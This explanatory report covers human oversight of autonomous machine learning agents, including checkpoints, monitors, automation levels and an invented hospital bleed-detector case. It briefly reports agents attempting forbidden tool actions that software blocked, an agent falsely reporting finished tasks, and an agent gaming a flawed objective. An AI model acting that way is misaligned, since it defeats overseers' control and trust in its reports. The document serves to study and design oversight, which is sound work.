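# Human control over autonomous machine learning systems and the coordination of human roles in their development

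## Autonomous machine learning systems and the people who build them

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. For most of its history, people made nearly all the decisions involved, such as what to predict, which data to use, which kind of program to fit and whether the result was good enough to use. Software now makes many of these decisions. An autonomous machine learning system carries out steps of building, running or improving a model without a person deciding each step. People still set its aims, supply its data and answer for its results. Human control over such systems concerns how these people can still direct, correct and stop work that they no longer do by hand. They usually hold different jobs, often in different departments, so the subject also includes coordinating their roles.

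### Models, and the work of making one

A model is a rule that turns an input into an output. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), in *AutonoML*, a survey of attempts to automate machine learning, write it as a function M: Q → R, from possible queries to possible responses. The function approximates an ideal mapping that nobody knows in full. Their simplest example is a straight line, y = ax + b, where a and b are the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit examples. The line might start at (a, b) = (1, 0). Given a set of x values, each paired with its correct y, an algorithm then finds the line with the smallest total squared error and sets the parameters to, say, (2, 5). A model that interprets brain scans has millions of parameters and needs many rounds of adjustment, but the principle is the same.

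Evaluation measures how well the trained model does on examples with known answers. Kedziora and colleagues distinguish validation, which is used to tune settings and choose between candidates, from testing, which assesses the finished model's performance. Each needs its own data, separate from the training examples, because a model can score well on cases it has in effect memorised and then fail on the next patient. Deployment puts the model to practical use. If conditions later change and no longer match the training data, the parameters need adjusting again, which Kedziora and colleagues call adaptation.

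Suppose, as an invented but fairly ordinary example, that a hospital uses software to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The software computes the probability of a bleed for every head scan from the emergency department and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologists' reading list. A radiologist still reads every scan. The hospital's developers have also set up an agent, a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as editing code or launching training runs. The agent proposes, trains and scores new versions of the bleed detector.

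The development pipeline is the sequence of stages that leads from a stated problem to a monitored product. *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) divides it into problem formulation, data engineering, model development, deployment, and monitoring with maintenance.

The product owner and domain experts are mainly responsible for formulating the problem. The product owner is accountable for the product's purpose and contents, and the domain experts know the field in which people will use it. At the hospital, these are the head of emergency imaging and a senior neuroradiologist. They have to decide whether an old bleed that needs no treatment counts as a bleed, and how many false alarms they would accept to miss one fewer case. They can't take that number from a general standard of accuracy, because the acceptable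 error rate depends on the use. Khuat and colleagues remark that people may put up with disliking 40% of the songs a service recommends, while a 20% false-positive rate in recommended criminal convictions would be abysmal. Developers (the data scientists and engineers who build the model and the software around it) then turn these decisions into an objective, the measurable quantity that the system has to improve.

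In data engineering, developers collect and clean the data, and annotators label it. The hospital's annotators are radiology trainees who mark the blood on archived scans, and the neuroradiologist settles their disagreements. Compliance staff, who check the work against law, contract and internal policy, confirm that the hospital may use its patients' scans in this way.

The developers are responsible for model development. They choose a type of model, a measure of success and a way of training, and they compare the results. The hospital's agent does most of its work at this stage. Before deployment, the product owner looks at the test results and decides whether to release the new version, the compliance officer checks that the release meets the hospital's obligations, and the developers connect the new version to the imaging software.

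Monitoring is then the job of overseers, who are assigned to watch a system and have the authority to intervene. The hospital's two overseers are a clinical safety officer, who tracks the tool's errors in daily use and can withdraw it, and the lead developer, who monitors the agent and can pause its training runs.

In practice, the interests and obligations of the various parties usually span more than one stage, as Khuat and colleagues note. People need the neuroradiologist's knowledge, for example, when they state the problem, settle labels and read test results, and again when radiologists complain about the tool. In a small team, one person may be developer, product owner and overseer at once, which reduces the number of meetings but removes the check that separate people would provide on each other's work.

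### From AutoML to agents

Training has run on computers since the 1950s, but according to Kedziora and colleagues, nearly everything around it stayed manual, including choosing the model and how to judge it. AutoML software takes over part of this work by searching automatically for a good model and settings. People influence the search by defining the space of options and the score used to compare them. A typical AutoML program picks a combination of model type and hyperparameters (settings that stay fixed during training, such as the number of layers in a network), trains the model, scores it on validation data, uses the score to guide the next pick, and stops when its time budget runs out.

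According to Kedziora and colleagues, autonomous machine learning lets non-experts build models, produces solutions faster and with more consistent quality, and leaves less room for human error. Among the risks they name are misuse by people who do not understand machine learning and models that nobody can interpret where the stakes are high. Khuat and colleagues add that AutoML was meant to make human involvement optional, but many tools hide their workings so thoroughly that users with relevant knowledge cannot contribute it.

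An AutoML run ends when it has found a model. In 2020 Kedziora and colleagues proposed autonomous machine learning, or "AutonoML", in which systems design, construct, deploy and maintain models by themselves, and people ideally only set up the task and provide expert knowledge. Continuous adaptation distinguishes these systems from AutoML. If the invented hospital bought a new scanner and the images changed, an AutonoML system would detect the drop in the model's performance and retrain it without being asked. Kedziora and colleagues offered a conceptual framework for such a system without claiming it was the best one, and left open how much autonomy is appropriate in which setting. Two years later Khuat and colleagues expected problem formulation to be the last stage that still needed people.

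Agents have since automated machine learning in a different way. An AutoML program searches a space that someone defined in advance, whereas an agent writes code, so it can change how the data are loaded, rewrite the training procedure or devise an experiment that no one listed. This makes agents far more useful, but people can no longer limit what the system will try just by listing the options.

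Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026. The company, which develops the language model Claude, gave a group of Claude-based agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, with roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the winning methods did not transfer cleanly to models of production scale.

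Developers are also automating some of the work of annotators. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes the large-scale use of language models to filter training data and grade answers, tasks that used to require human judgement. One participant from a leading AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

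### How much of the work is automated

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and concern its own code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, the share was above 90% of "contributions" by September. The two figures do not establish a trend, because they may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution or specify how much of the code reaches production without human changes. The September figure also rests on internal records that no third party has verified. Authorship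 is a poor measure of control in any case, since an engineer who specifies a change, reads the result and rejects half of it makes most of the decisions without writing any of the code.

A better measure for this report would track who directs the work, and Anthropic has tried to build one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The first measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI may do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports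 that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

Anthropic derived these shares from internal documents such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's own reservations that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The index also does not distinguish an engineer who follows every step from one who only glances at a weekly summary, because "supervises" covers both.

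One outside check came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a composite of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The article also reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder took METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can test little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration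 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its highest-level conclusions.

The figures also do not carry over to a hospital. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers at the leading companies know their own models unusually well and choose tasks to suit them, and that the companies tailor the models to the work these researchers do.

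### Oversight, in the loop and on the loop

Human oversight is the assigned human work of monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce harm. This definition follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which adds that oversight is deliberate and that several people may share it. An organisation has to name these people, train them and give them a place in its structure, and European law now requires such people for high-risk systems. The paper's example of shared oversight is a tool that looks for haemorrhages on head CT scans, much like the invented one. A radiologist corrects the output for a single patient, a developer watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The three see different evidence over different periods and have different remedies.

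Whether the system waits for the overseer makes a large practical difference. With a person in the loop, the system stops until that person decides. At the hospital, release is a checkpoint, a fixed point where the system must stop for human approval, so no version the agent has trained reaches a patient before the product owner approves it. With a person on the loop, the system continues by itself while someone watches and can redirect or stop it. The agent launches training runs overnight in this way, and the lead developer can halt them. One system can combine both arrangements, and finer scales of automation define levels between them.

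Keeping a person in the loop gives stronger control than keeping one on the loop if the person has time to think. A developer who has to approve two hundred steps a day will soon approve them without reading them. With a person on the loop, the system can act before anyone looks. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before execution, and a separate system reviewed the records afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 a week reached a human. At that scale, people could not approve every action, and the quality of human oversight depends heavily on the software that selects the 50 transcripts.

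### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty with this kind of arrangement in a 1983 paper on industrial process control. *Ironies of Automation* starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These are likely to be hard, and they are an arbitrary collection because nobody designed them as a job. Typically the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

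Automation makes operators worse at both duties. Skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a plant run may be inexperienced at controlling it manually, which is needed only when conditions are abnormal. Monitoring suffers because people cannot sustain effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. It is also odd to ask a person to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first generation of operators brings skills from manual work that later generations will never have acquired.

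The division of labour in machine learning looks similar. Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review the coding they used to do themselves, and it sees the remaining human advantage as judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It has tested this on records of real research sessions, using a Claude model as judge. At 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, the judge preferred the best model's proposed next step to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The evidence on erosion of skill is thinner and anecdotal, though it fits Bainbridge's argument. One employee had not written any code for about five months, and another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to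 anymore".

The analogy is weaker in two respects. People can usually stop a failing training run and examine it at leisure, which they can't do with a chemical reactor, and software can help with the checking. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that an automated reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But human code review has still become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Toner and colleagues expect oversight to decline as automation grows, because less research output will be human-readable, people will have less time to read it, and competition will press them to move faster.

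### Why control depends on coordination

According to Gaube and colleagues, to intervene well an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough influence over the system to change it. Organisations tend to think of the influence, since a stop button is easy to specify, but the understanding is harder to provide because most of it comes from other people's work.

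Suppose the hospital's labelling instructions don't cover very thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, and most of the trainees leave them unmarked. The agent, whose objective is to match the labels, trains a version that gives such bleeds a low probability. This version scores better than the old one because the same trainees labelled the test scans under the same instructions. The product owner sees a higher score and approves the release. The safety officer then watches a display that also counts errors against those labels. It shows fewer errors than before, so she has no reason to withdraw the tool, although she has full authority to do so.

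She could avoid relying on the labels by having someone reread a sample of raw scans, a sensible precaution that would probably catch the fault in time. But she would need the neuroradiologist to reread the scans, the product owner to decide whether thin bleeds fall within the tool's purpose, and the developers to rebuild the test set and the agent's objective accordingly. Until they do, the agent will keep producing versions with the same blind spot, however promptly she withdraws each one. Some of the trainees may well have wondered about thin bleeds while labelling, but whether the safety officer hears of it depends on whether the hospital has given them someone to tell.

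## Deciding what the system may do alone and what people decide

At the invented hospital, the agent may train new versions of the bleed detector overnight, but it may not release one. People easily forget to assign the dozen other decisions between training and release. For example, someone has to decide whether the agent may use a new batch of scans, whether a candidate version is worth keeping, and who may change the score that the agent tries to improve. If the hospital doesn't assign these decisions, the agent will follow its software's defaults, which usually let it continue.

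### A procedure for dividing the decisions

There is probably no general answer to how much autonomy a system should have, but an organisation can answer the question separately for each decision in its development pipeline. It starts by listing these decisions, stage by stage. A good entry names a single change, such as admitting new scans to the training data or replacing the version in clinical use. An entry such as "model development" is too broad to be useful.

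The next step is to rate each decision for possible harm, reversibility and how soon an error would show. Possible harm means the worst plausible result if the decision is wrong and nobody corrects it. A failed training run wastes computing time, whereas a bad release may push a patient with a bleed down the reading list. Reversibility covers the consequences of a decision as well as the setting it changes. The hospital can reinstall last month's version in minutes, but it can't undo an hour's delay in a patient's care. How soon an error would show is the easiest rating to neglect. A crash shows at once, but a wrong definition of a bleed may never show in the tool's statistics, because they use the same definition.

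The ratings then point to one of four arrangements:

- Full human decision: a person makes the choice, and the system at most supplies information. This suits questions about what the system is for, because no score can reveal that the aim behind it is wrong.
- Checkpoint: this suits decisions with serious or lasting consequences, provided that a person can judge the proposal in the time available.
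- On-the-loop supervision: this suits work whose errors come to light, and which people can undo, before much damage occurs.
- Full autonomy: the system acts and keeps a record, and nobody watches. This suits cheap, reversible steps that an automatic check can verify.

The ratings depend on one another. A training run is harmless only because people must approve each new version before it reaches patients. If the hospital let the agent release its own versions, it would have to rate every earlier decision again. Actions that reduce risk need less permission than actions that add it. If being off is safe, for example, a tool needs less permission to switch itself off when it malfunctions than to switch itself back on.

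Finally, someone should multiply the expected number of decisions by the minutes each one needs. If the total exceeds the time people have, they won't be able to review every decision properly at the checkpoint.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles remotely at different degrees of automation, and described ten levels. At level 1 a person makes every decision, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action and leaves the person time to stop it. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only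 if it decides to. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to act at all.

Levels 1 to 4 correspond roughly to full human decision-making, level 5 to a checkpoint, levels 6 and 7 to on-the-loop supervision, and the remaining levels to full autonomy. The step from level 5 to level 6, which moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, matters most in practice.

A single level of automation for a whole system can mislead, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing some of it, so they proposed judging a design first by its effect on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

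For a release at the hospital, software gathers the scans and computes the scores with almost no human help. A person approves the release, and software installs it. The decision is at level 5, while the other three functions are much higher. The product owner could approve a version that overlooked thin bleeds because software had done the analysis behind the decision. When an organisation reserves a decision for a person, it should therefore keep some of the gathering or analysis manual too, for instance by having the neuroradiologist read a few dozen raw scans before each release.

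The levels describe permissions better than they predict behaviour. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), lists levels from high to low but requires an active role for users at every level.

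### What should bring a person in

A level determines what the system may do in ordinary circumstances, but the organisation also has to decide which events call for a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which software outside the agents compares their actions with a written specification. The design has three triggers for human review. At fixed checkpoints, the software intercepts a listed action, shows it to a reviewer with its context, and resumes according to the answer. An agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain or its instructions are ambiguous, and a coordinating program can raise an alarm when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

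An organisation needs all three because each misses some problems. Fixed checkpoints cover only situations that someone foresaw. An agent requests human input only if it detects its own uncertainty, so it won't do so when it is confident but wrong. An alarm can catch a harmful combination of harmless steps (Luo and Leon-Garcia's example is a database query followed by a message to an outsider), but only if its designers chose suitable signals and limits.

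Luo and Leon-Garcia also built a prototype and ran it 50 times in each of three scenarios. Reviews interrupted each run 1.3 to 9.3 times on average, depending on the scenario. When they showed the agents tools they had no permission to use, the agents attempted dozens of forbidden actions, and the software blocked them all. These tests are decent evidence that software can make an agent stop, but they provide no evidence about human judgement because a script approved every review request.

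*NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries out geographical research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. At fixed checkpoints, the user approves the research idea, any access to data that requires credentials or a very large download, the use of synthetic data, the report of findings before the agent drafts the paper, and the final submission. Between these checkpoints the agent works alone, including up to four rounds of criticising and revising its own analysis, and asks a person for help if it gets stuck. The checkpoints are a good model for other pipelines because most of them come just before a mistake would become harder to correct or spread outside the system.

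An organisation can begin with strict approval checkpoints and relax them as the agent proves reliable. The more harm an error could do, the more evidence this takes. If reviewers have checked n decisions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 6% after fifty decisions and 1% after 300. The lead developer could accept wasting 6% of training runs, so fifty decisions may be enough there. A hospital that releases four versions a year would need 75 years to collect the 300 error-free releases that a 1% limit requires.

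The record also applies only to a particular agent making one kind of decision. If the developers replace the underlying language model or give the agent a new kind of data, the count should start again. Approvals that a tired reviewer gave without checking shouldn't count.

### Checkpoints at every stage: A-MLE

In 2026, two groups at Meta automated the improvement of models that rank what users see, but they divided the decisions between people and the system differently. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works on many of the company's advertising models. An engineer gives it a model, an objective and a computing budget. Each session ends with either a proposed improvement or a record that the agent found none.

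A-MLE stops for an engineer at every stage boundary. After it generates ideas, the engineer approves one or substitutes another. After it plans the experiments, the engineer confirms the plan and the computing resources it may use. When the runs finish, the engineer confirms the results and the statistics. The agent then writes a proposal, which the engineer revises and sends through the company's standard review. At any boundary, the engineer can request changes or end the session.

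Gao and colleagues argue that this limits the damage from any single decision, giving the example of catching an invented code change before training starts. But none of the checkpoints they list comes between the code change and training. The agent edits the code, tests it and starts training in a single stage, after the reviewer has approved the plan and before the reviewer sees results. Automatic checks before launch catch calls to functions that don't exist, which is a sensible use of software because it does such checks faster than people can. Still, a hospital that copied the design would be wrong to assume that someone reads the code before it runs.

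The later checkpoints guard against errors of judgement. Gao and colleagues found that the agent sometimes promoted a candidate after a single run even though the results varied enough to require a repeat. When it used weaker language models, it sometimes falsely reported that it had finished a task. A rule that automatically triggers repeat runs greatly reduced the premature promotions.

It is hard to say how well the arrangement works overall. Gao and colleagues report "multiple times" as many completed iterations per engineer-week and a "much higher" acceptance rate for proposals, but they give no absolute figures for either, so readers can't work out how much reviewing time an iteration takes. On one experimental model, the agent reduced prediction error on stored data by 0.44% to 2.56%. It also answered 68% of questions about routine operations correctly, against 16% for an agent without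 the specialist knowledge. These results measure the agent's performance but don't show whether the checkpoints improved it.

### Supervision on the loop: MLE Agents

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes an agent that worked on the model that ranks the suggestions users see when they tap Meta's search bar, before they type. For each candidate version of the model, the agent proposed one change, wrote the code, trained the model, read the score and decided whether to keep the change, without waiting for anyone. Each round tested about seven candidates at once, along with a variance probe, an extra run that measures how much scores vary by chance.

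The agent completed 1,097 candidates in 31 days and accepted 325. In a live test of about a week, search volume was 0.23% higher among users who got the final model than among those who got the existing one (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). Engineers kept control of the objective, the search direction, the review of the final model and the live test.

The objective combined two measures of prediction error:

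L = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

Click error measures how far off the model is in predicting whether a user will tap a suggestion, and downstream error does the same for what the user does next. Both are normalised entropies, which compare the model's errors with those of a model that always predicts the average rate, so lower is better. The engineers gave downstream error more weight because, in earlier experiments, improvements in it had correlated more closely with improvements in live use. L fell from about 0.6611 (0.3 × 0.7056 + 0.7 × 0.6421) to 0.6388. Both errors fell, and the downstream term accounts for about 85% of the reduction in L.

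The weights set how much the agent will let one error rise in exchange for a fall in the other. If a change lowers the downstream error by 0.003 and raises the click error by 0.005, L falls by 0.7 × 0.003 − 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0006, and the agent keeps the change. No engineer reviews that trade-off individually, because the engineers approved all trade-offs of this kind when they chose the weights. That choice therefore has much larger consequences than it appears to.

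This went wrong in the previous generation of the system, whose objective was Click AUPRC, a measure of how well the model predicts clicks. The measure gave too much weight to results that were trivially easy to predict because the user was heading for a known destination. The agent found changes that raised the score, but the gains did not reliably carry over to live use. An engineer reviewing each change would have seen a real rise in the score and had little reason to object. The engineers solved the problem by replacing the objective.

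#### The acceptance threshold

Training is partly random, so the same configuration scores slightly differently each time. The agent therefore accepted a candidate only if it beat the variance probe from the same round by at least 0.0005. Li and colleagues derived this threshold from the average difference between past probe runs.

That threshold is low, because many chance differences are larger than the average one. Suppose they follow a bell curve around zero with an average size of 0.0005. A change with no effect would then pass about 21% of the time, so if all 1,097 candidates had been useless, the agent would still have accepted around 230. The 325 changes it did accept don't necessarily include 230 flukes, because some candidates helped and many did harm, and harmful changes pass less often. But Li and colleagues are right to treat the acceptances as search decisions rather than established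 improvements. In one case the agent reversed a change only after 18 further experiments had shown that it did harm. The candidates in a round also share a comparison, so one unlucky probe makes all of them look good.

A more cautious organisation could double the threshold. On the same assumption, this would cut the false acceptance rate for useless changes to about 6%, but it would also discard more small real improvements. Alternatively, the organisation could rerun every accepted candidate against a fresh probe, which would bring the rate below 5%. In a campaign like Meta's, this would have added 325 runs to the 1,252 that the system completed.

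#### Failed ideas and a missing cost

On-the-loop supervision lets engineers redirect the agent without stopping it. In the earlier generation, the agent tried eight changes to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), and all eight failed. An engineer then steered it towards changes in the model's architecture. Engineers now give this kind of guidance through a blocklist of failed ideas, which the agent receives before every round. The system automatically adds rejected ideas with their measured loss, and engineers can add their own entries. They can also suggest ideas when progress stalls. Their changes take effect in the next round.

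The blocklist reduced the repetition but did not end it. It also steers the agent away from retrying useful changes that failed by chance. For example, a change with a true benefit of exactly 0.0005 has only an even chance of passing the threshold. Someone should probably review the list now and then and remove the changes that failed most narrowly.

The live test also revealed that the final model took longer to show its results on screen. The objective didn't include speed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent optimising only for quality doesn't surface such trade-offs by itself. The engineers accepted the delay in exchange for the extra searches. That may have been the right decision, but they could make it only at the end, for all the retained changes together. If they had set a limit on delay at the start, the agent could have rejected slow candidates as it went along.

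### Why control moved away from individual candidates

Approving every candidate would have taken most of an engineer's time. There were 1,097 candidates in 31 days, or about 35 a day. At ten minutes each, which is fairly little time to judge an unfamiliar architecture, reviewing them would have taken about six hours a day including weekends, or more than eight hours a day on weekdays alone.

Waiting for a reviewer would have lost even more time. The agent completed 131 rounds, or one every 5.7 hours, day and night. If a round ended at seven in the evening and the reviewer arrived at nine the next morning, the agent would lose enough time for two more rounds. The campaign also produced 2,798 failed or repeated attempts, mostly because of temporary infrastructure faults. The system resubmitted such jobs automatically, up to twice each. Asking permission would have added about 90 routine decisions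 a day.

The reviewer would have contributed little. An engineer who sees an improvement of 0.0006 has no better way than the threshold to tell whether it is progress or luck. An engineer might notice that a change would be awkward to deploy, but could notice this just as well in the final review. A wrongly accepted candidate did little harm in the meantime, because no candidate reached users before that review, and the system stored each accepted change as a separate edit that engineers could trace and replay.

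The decisions that the engineers kept have very different ratings. A mistake in the objective affects every candidate and does not show in the offline scores. A poor search direction shows only gradually, as a run of failures. A bad final model reaches users. Human control moved to these points because a decision there affects hundreds of candidates or is the last chance to prevent harm. A-MLE has many checkpoints, but its reviewers similarly approve ideas, plans and results rather than individual lines of code.

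None of this proves that on-the-loop supervision works better. The earlier generation of MLE Agents accepted 10 of 64 experiments (15.6%), and the later one accepted 29.6% of its candidates. Li and colleagues say this is not a controlled comparison, because the objective and the search budget also changed. The context the agent received and the number of candidates per round changed too. An acceptance rate is also a poor measure of success, since lowering the threshold can raise it.

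Li and colleagues suggest that the design of the loop matters more than the language model in it, but they concede that they never tried another model. They also did not run the campaign with an approval step for each candidate, or give human engineers the same roughly 360,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The live test supports the narrower conclusion that the whole arrangement, including the engineers' interventions, produced a model that increased search volume.

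### An allocation for the hospital

The hospital can borrow much of this approach, with some caution. Meta could try its final model on live users because a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of their time, whereas a missed bleed can kill a patient, and the hospital may not learn of it for weeks. The evidence for a release therefore has to come mostly from the test scans, so access to them needs its own decision. Every time the agent uses its score on those scans to adjust the model, it fits the model a little more closely to them, and the hospital can't undo this without collecting new scans. In the table below, the agent may use the validation scans freely but needs permission for the final test scans.

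The objective limits how long the tool may take to return a result, so that the agent can't sacrifice speed unnoticed. The agent also may not change its own permissions. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design likewise requires separate authorisation for any change to the permitted behaviour. The named people are from the invented hospital, and the alarm limits are starting values that the hospital would have to adjust with experience.

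| Decision | Possible harm | Reversible? | When an error would show | Arrangement | Who decides or watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define which bleeds count and how many false alarms are acceptable | High: the tool overlooks a whole type of bleed | Only by relabelling and retraining | Perhaps never in the tool's own statistics | Full human decision | Product owner, with the neuroradiologist |
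| Set the objective, its weights and its limits, including the longest acceptable delay | High: every candidate aims at the wrong target | Yes, before release | Late, after many candidates | Full human decision | Product owner and lead developer |
| Settle disputed labels | High: the model learns the mistake | Only by relabelling and retraining | Late, if the test labels share the mistake | Full human decision | Neuroradiologist |
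| Admit new patient scans to the training data | High: unlawful use of patient data | Not fully, once a model has learned from them | At an audit or after a complaint | Checkpoint | Compliance officer; the agent must also ask if scans come from an unfamiliar scanner |
| Choose which kinds of change to try | Low: wasted computing | Yes | Within days | On the loop | Lead developer; alarm after eight rejections in a row |
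| Start a training run within the budget | Low: wasted computing | Yes | Within hours | On the loop | Lead developer; alarm if a night costs twice the usual amount |
| Repeat a crashed run, at most twice | Very low | Yes | At once | Full autonomy | Nobody; the agent keeps a record |
| Keep or discard a candidate | Low, as long as release remains a checkpoint | Yes | At the next repeat run | Full autonomy | Nobody; the agent repeats each run before it keeps a change |
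| Score a candidate on the final test scans | Medium: the test becomes less trustworthy | No, except with new scans | After release | Checkpoint | Lead developer |
| Release a version | High: delayed diagnoses | The version yes, the delays no | Days to months | Checkpoint | Product owner, after the compliance officer's check |
| Switch the tool off after a technical fault | Low to medium: radiologists read scans in order of arrival | Yes | At once | On the loop | The tool switches itself off and alerts the clinical safety officer |
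| Switch the tool back on | High: the fault may persist | The setting yes, the delays no | Hours to weeks | Full human decision | Clinical safety officer |
| Change the agent's permissions, budget or checkpoints | High: other safeguards may disappear | The setting yes, actions in the meantime perhaps not | Perhaps only after an incident | Full human decision | Lead developer and clinical safety officer together |

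## Assigning oversight roles with the authority and knowledge they need

Assigning a decision to someone doesn't ensure that they can carry it out. The invented hospital relies on its clinical safety officer to withdraw the bleed detector if it becomes dangerous, but she may lack the password that switches it off, or hear of a problem weeks too late. Each overseer therefore needs a written role definition. It should state the person's task, authority, competence, information and time, name a deputy, and give the escalation route (whom to turn to with a problem they can't resolve).

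### Four conditions for effective oversight

These items follow from the account of effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the aim of reducing risk and argues that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on how the system is used. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing software that scores university applications may only need to be able to overrule a score and report the fault to the supplier. Oversight fails if the stop button is broken or if the organisation routinely ignores what the overseer does. The hospital would have this problem if its policy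 let the safety officer withdraw the tool but only the IT department, which closes at weekends, could switch it off.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The safety officer in the example of the thin bleeds lacked it because her display relied on the faulty labels.

Overseers have self-control if they can choose any course open to them and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. If the hospital's lead developer has to answer the agent's alarms at three in the morning after a full day's work, he may silence one without understanding what it is about, even though he has the knowledge and the means to intervene.

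An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests their due weight. A racist who overrules high scores for applicants of colour lacks such intentions, but conflicting duties are probably a more common cause of failure. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also check the ranking software for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable, the manager has a reason not to find any. The hospital's head of emergency imaging would face a similar conflict if she were safety officer as well as product owner, because withdrawing the tool would slow her own department.

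Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough in a particular setting. They argued for their definition but did not test it experimentally. The definition is useful for finding the weak point in a proposed arrangement, but it can't predict how often overseers will miss an error.

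### What goes into a role definition

The table derives the contents of a role definition from these conditions and fills them in for the clinical safety officer.

| Item | Condition it mainly supports | Entry for the clinical safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fitting intentions | Find and limit harm to patients from the bleed detector; patient safety comes before reporting speed |
| Authority | Causal power | Withdraw the tool at any hour without asking anyone, and decide when it may return |
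| Competence | Epistemic access | Experience in emergency imaging, training on the tool's past errors, and practice in switching it off |
| Information | Epistemic access | Every case in which a radiologist disagreed with the tool, a monthly sample of reread scans, and notice of each new version |
| Time | Self-control and epistemic access | Two half-days a week without clinical duties |
| Escalation route | Causal power and epistemic access | The neuroradiologist for disputed labels, the lead developer for faults in the model, and the medical director if either fails to respond within a day |
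| Deputy | All four, whenever she is away | A second safety officer with the same access and training, who does the job one week in four |

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the four conditions because a competent person is, roughly, one who knows what to do and can do it, which the conditions already cover. Competence still belongs in the role definition because an employer can check it before appointing someone, whereas a lack of knowledge in a particular situation may only become apparent after an accident.

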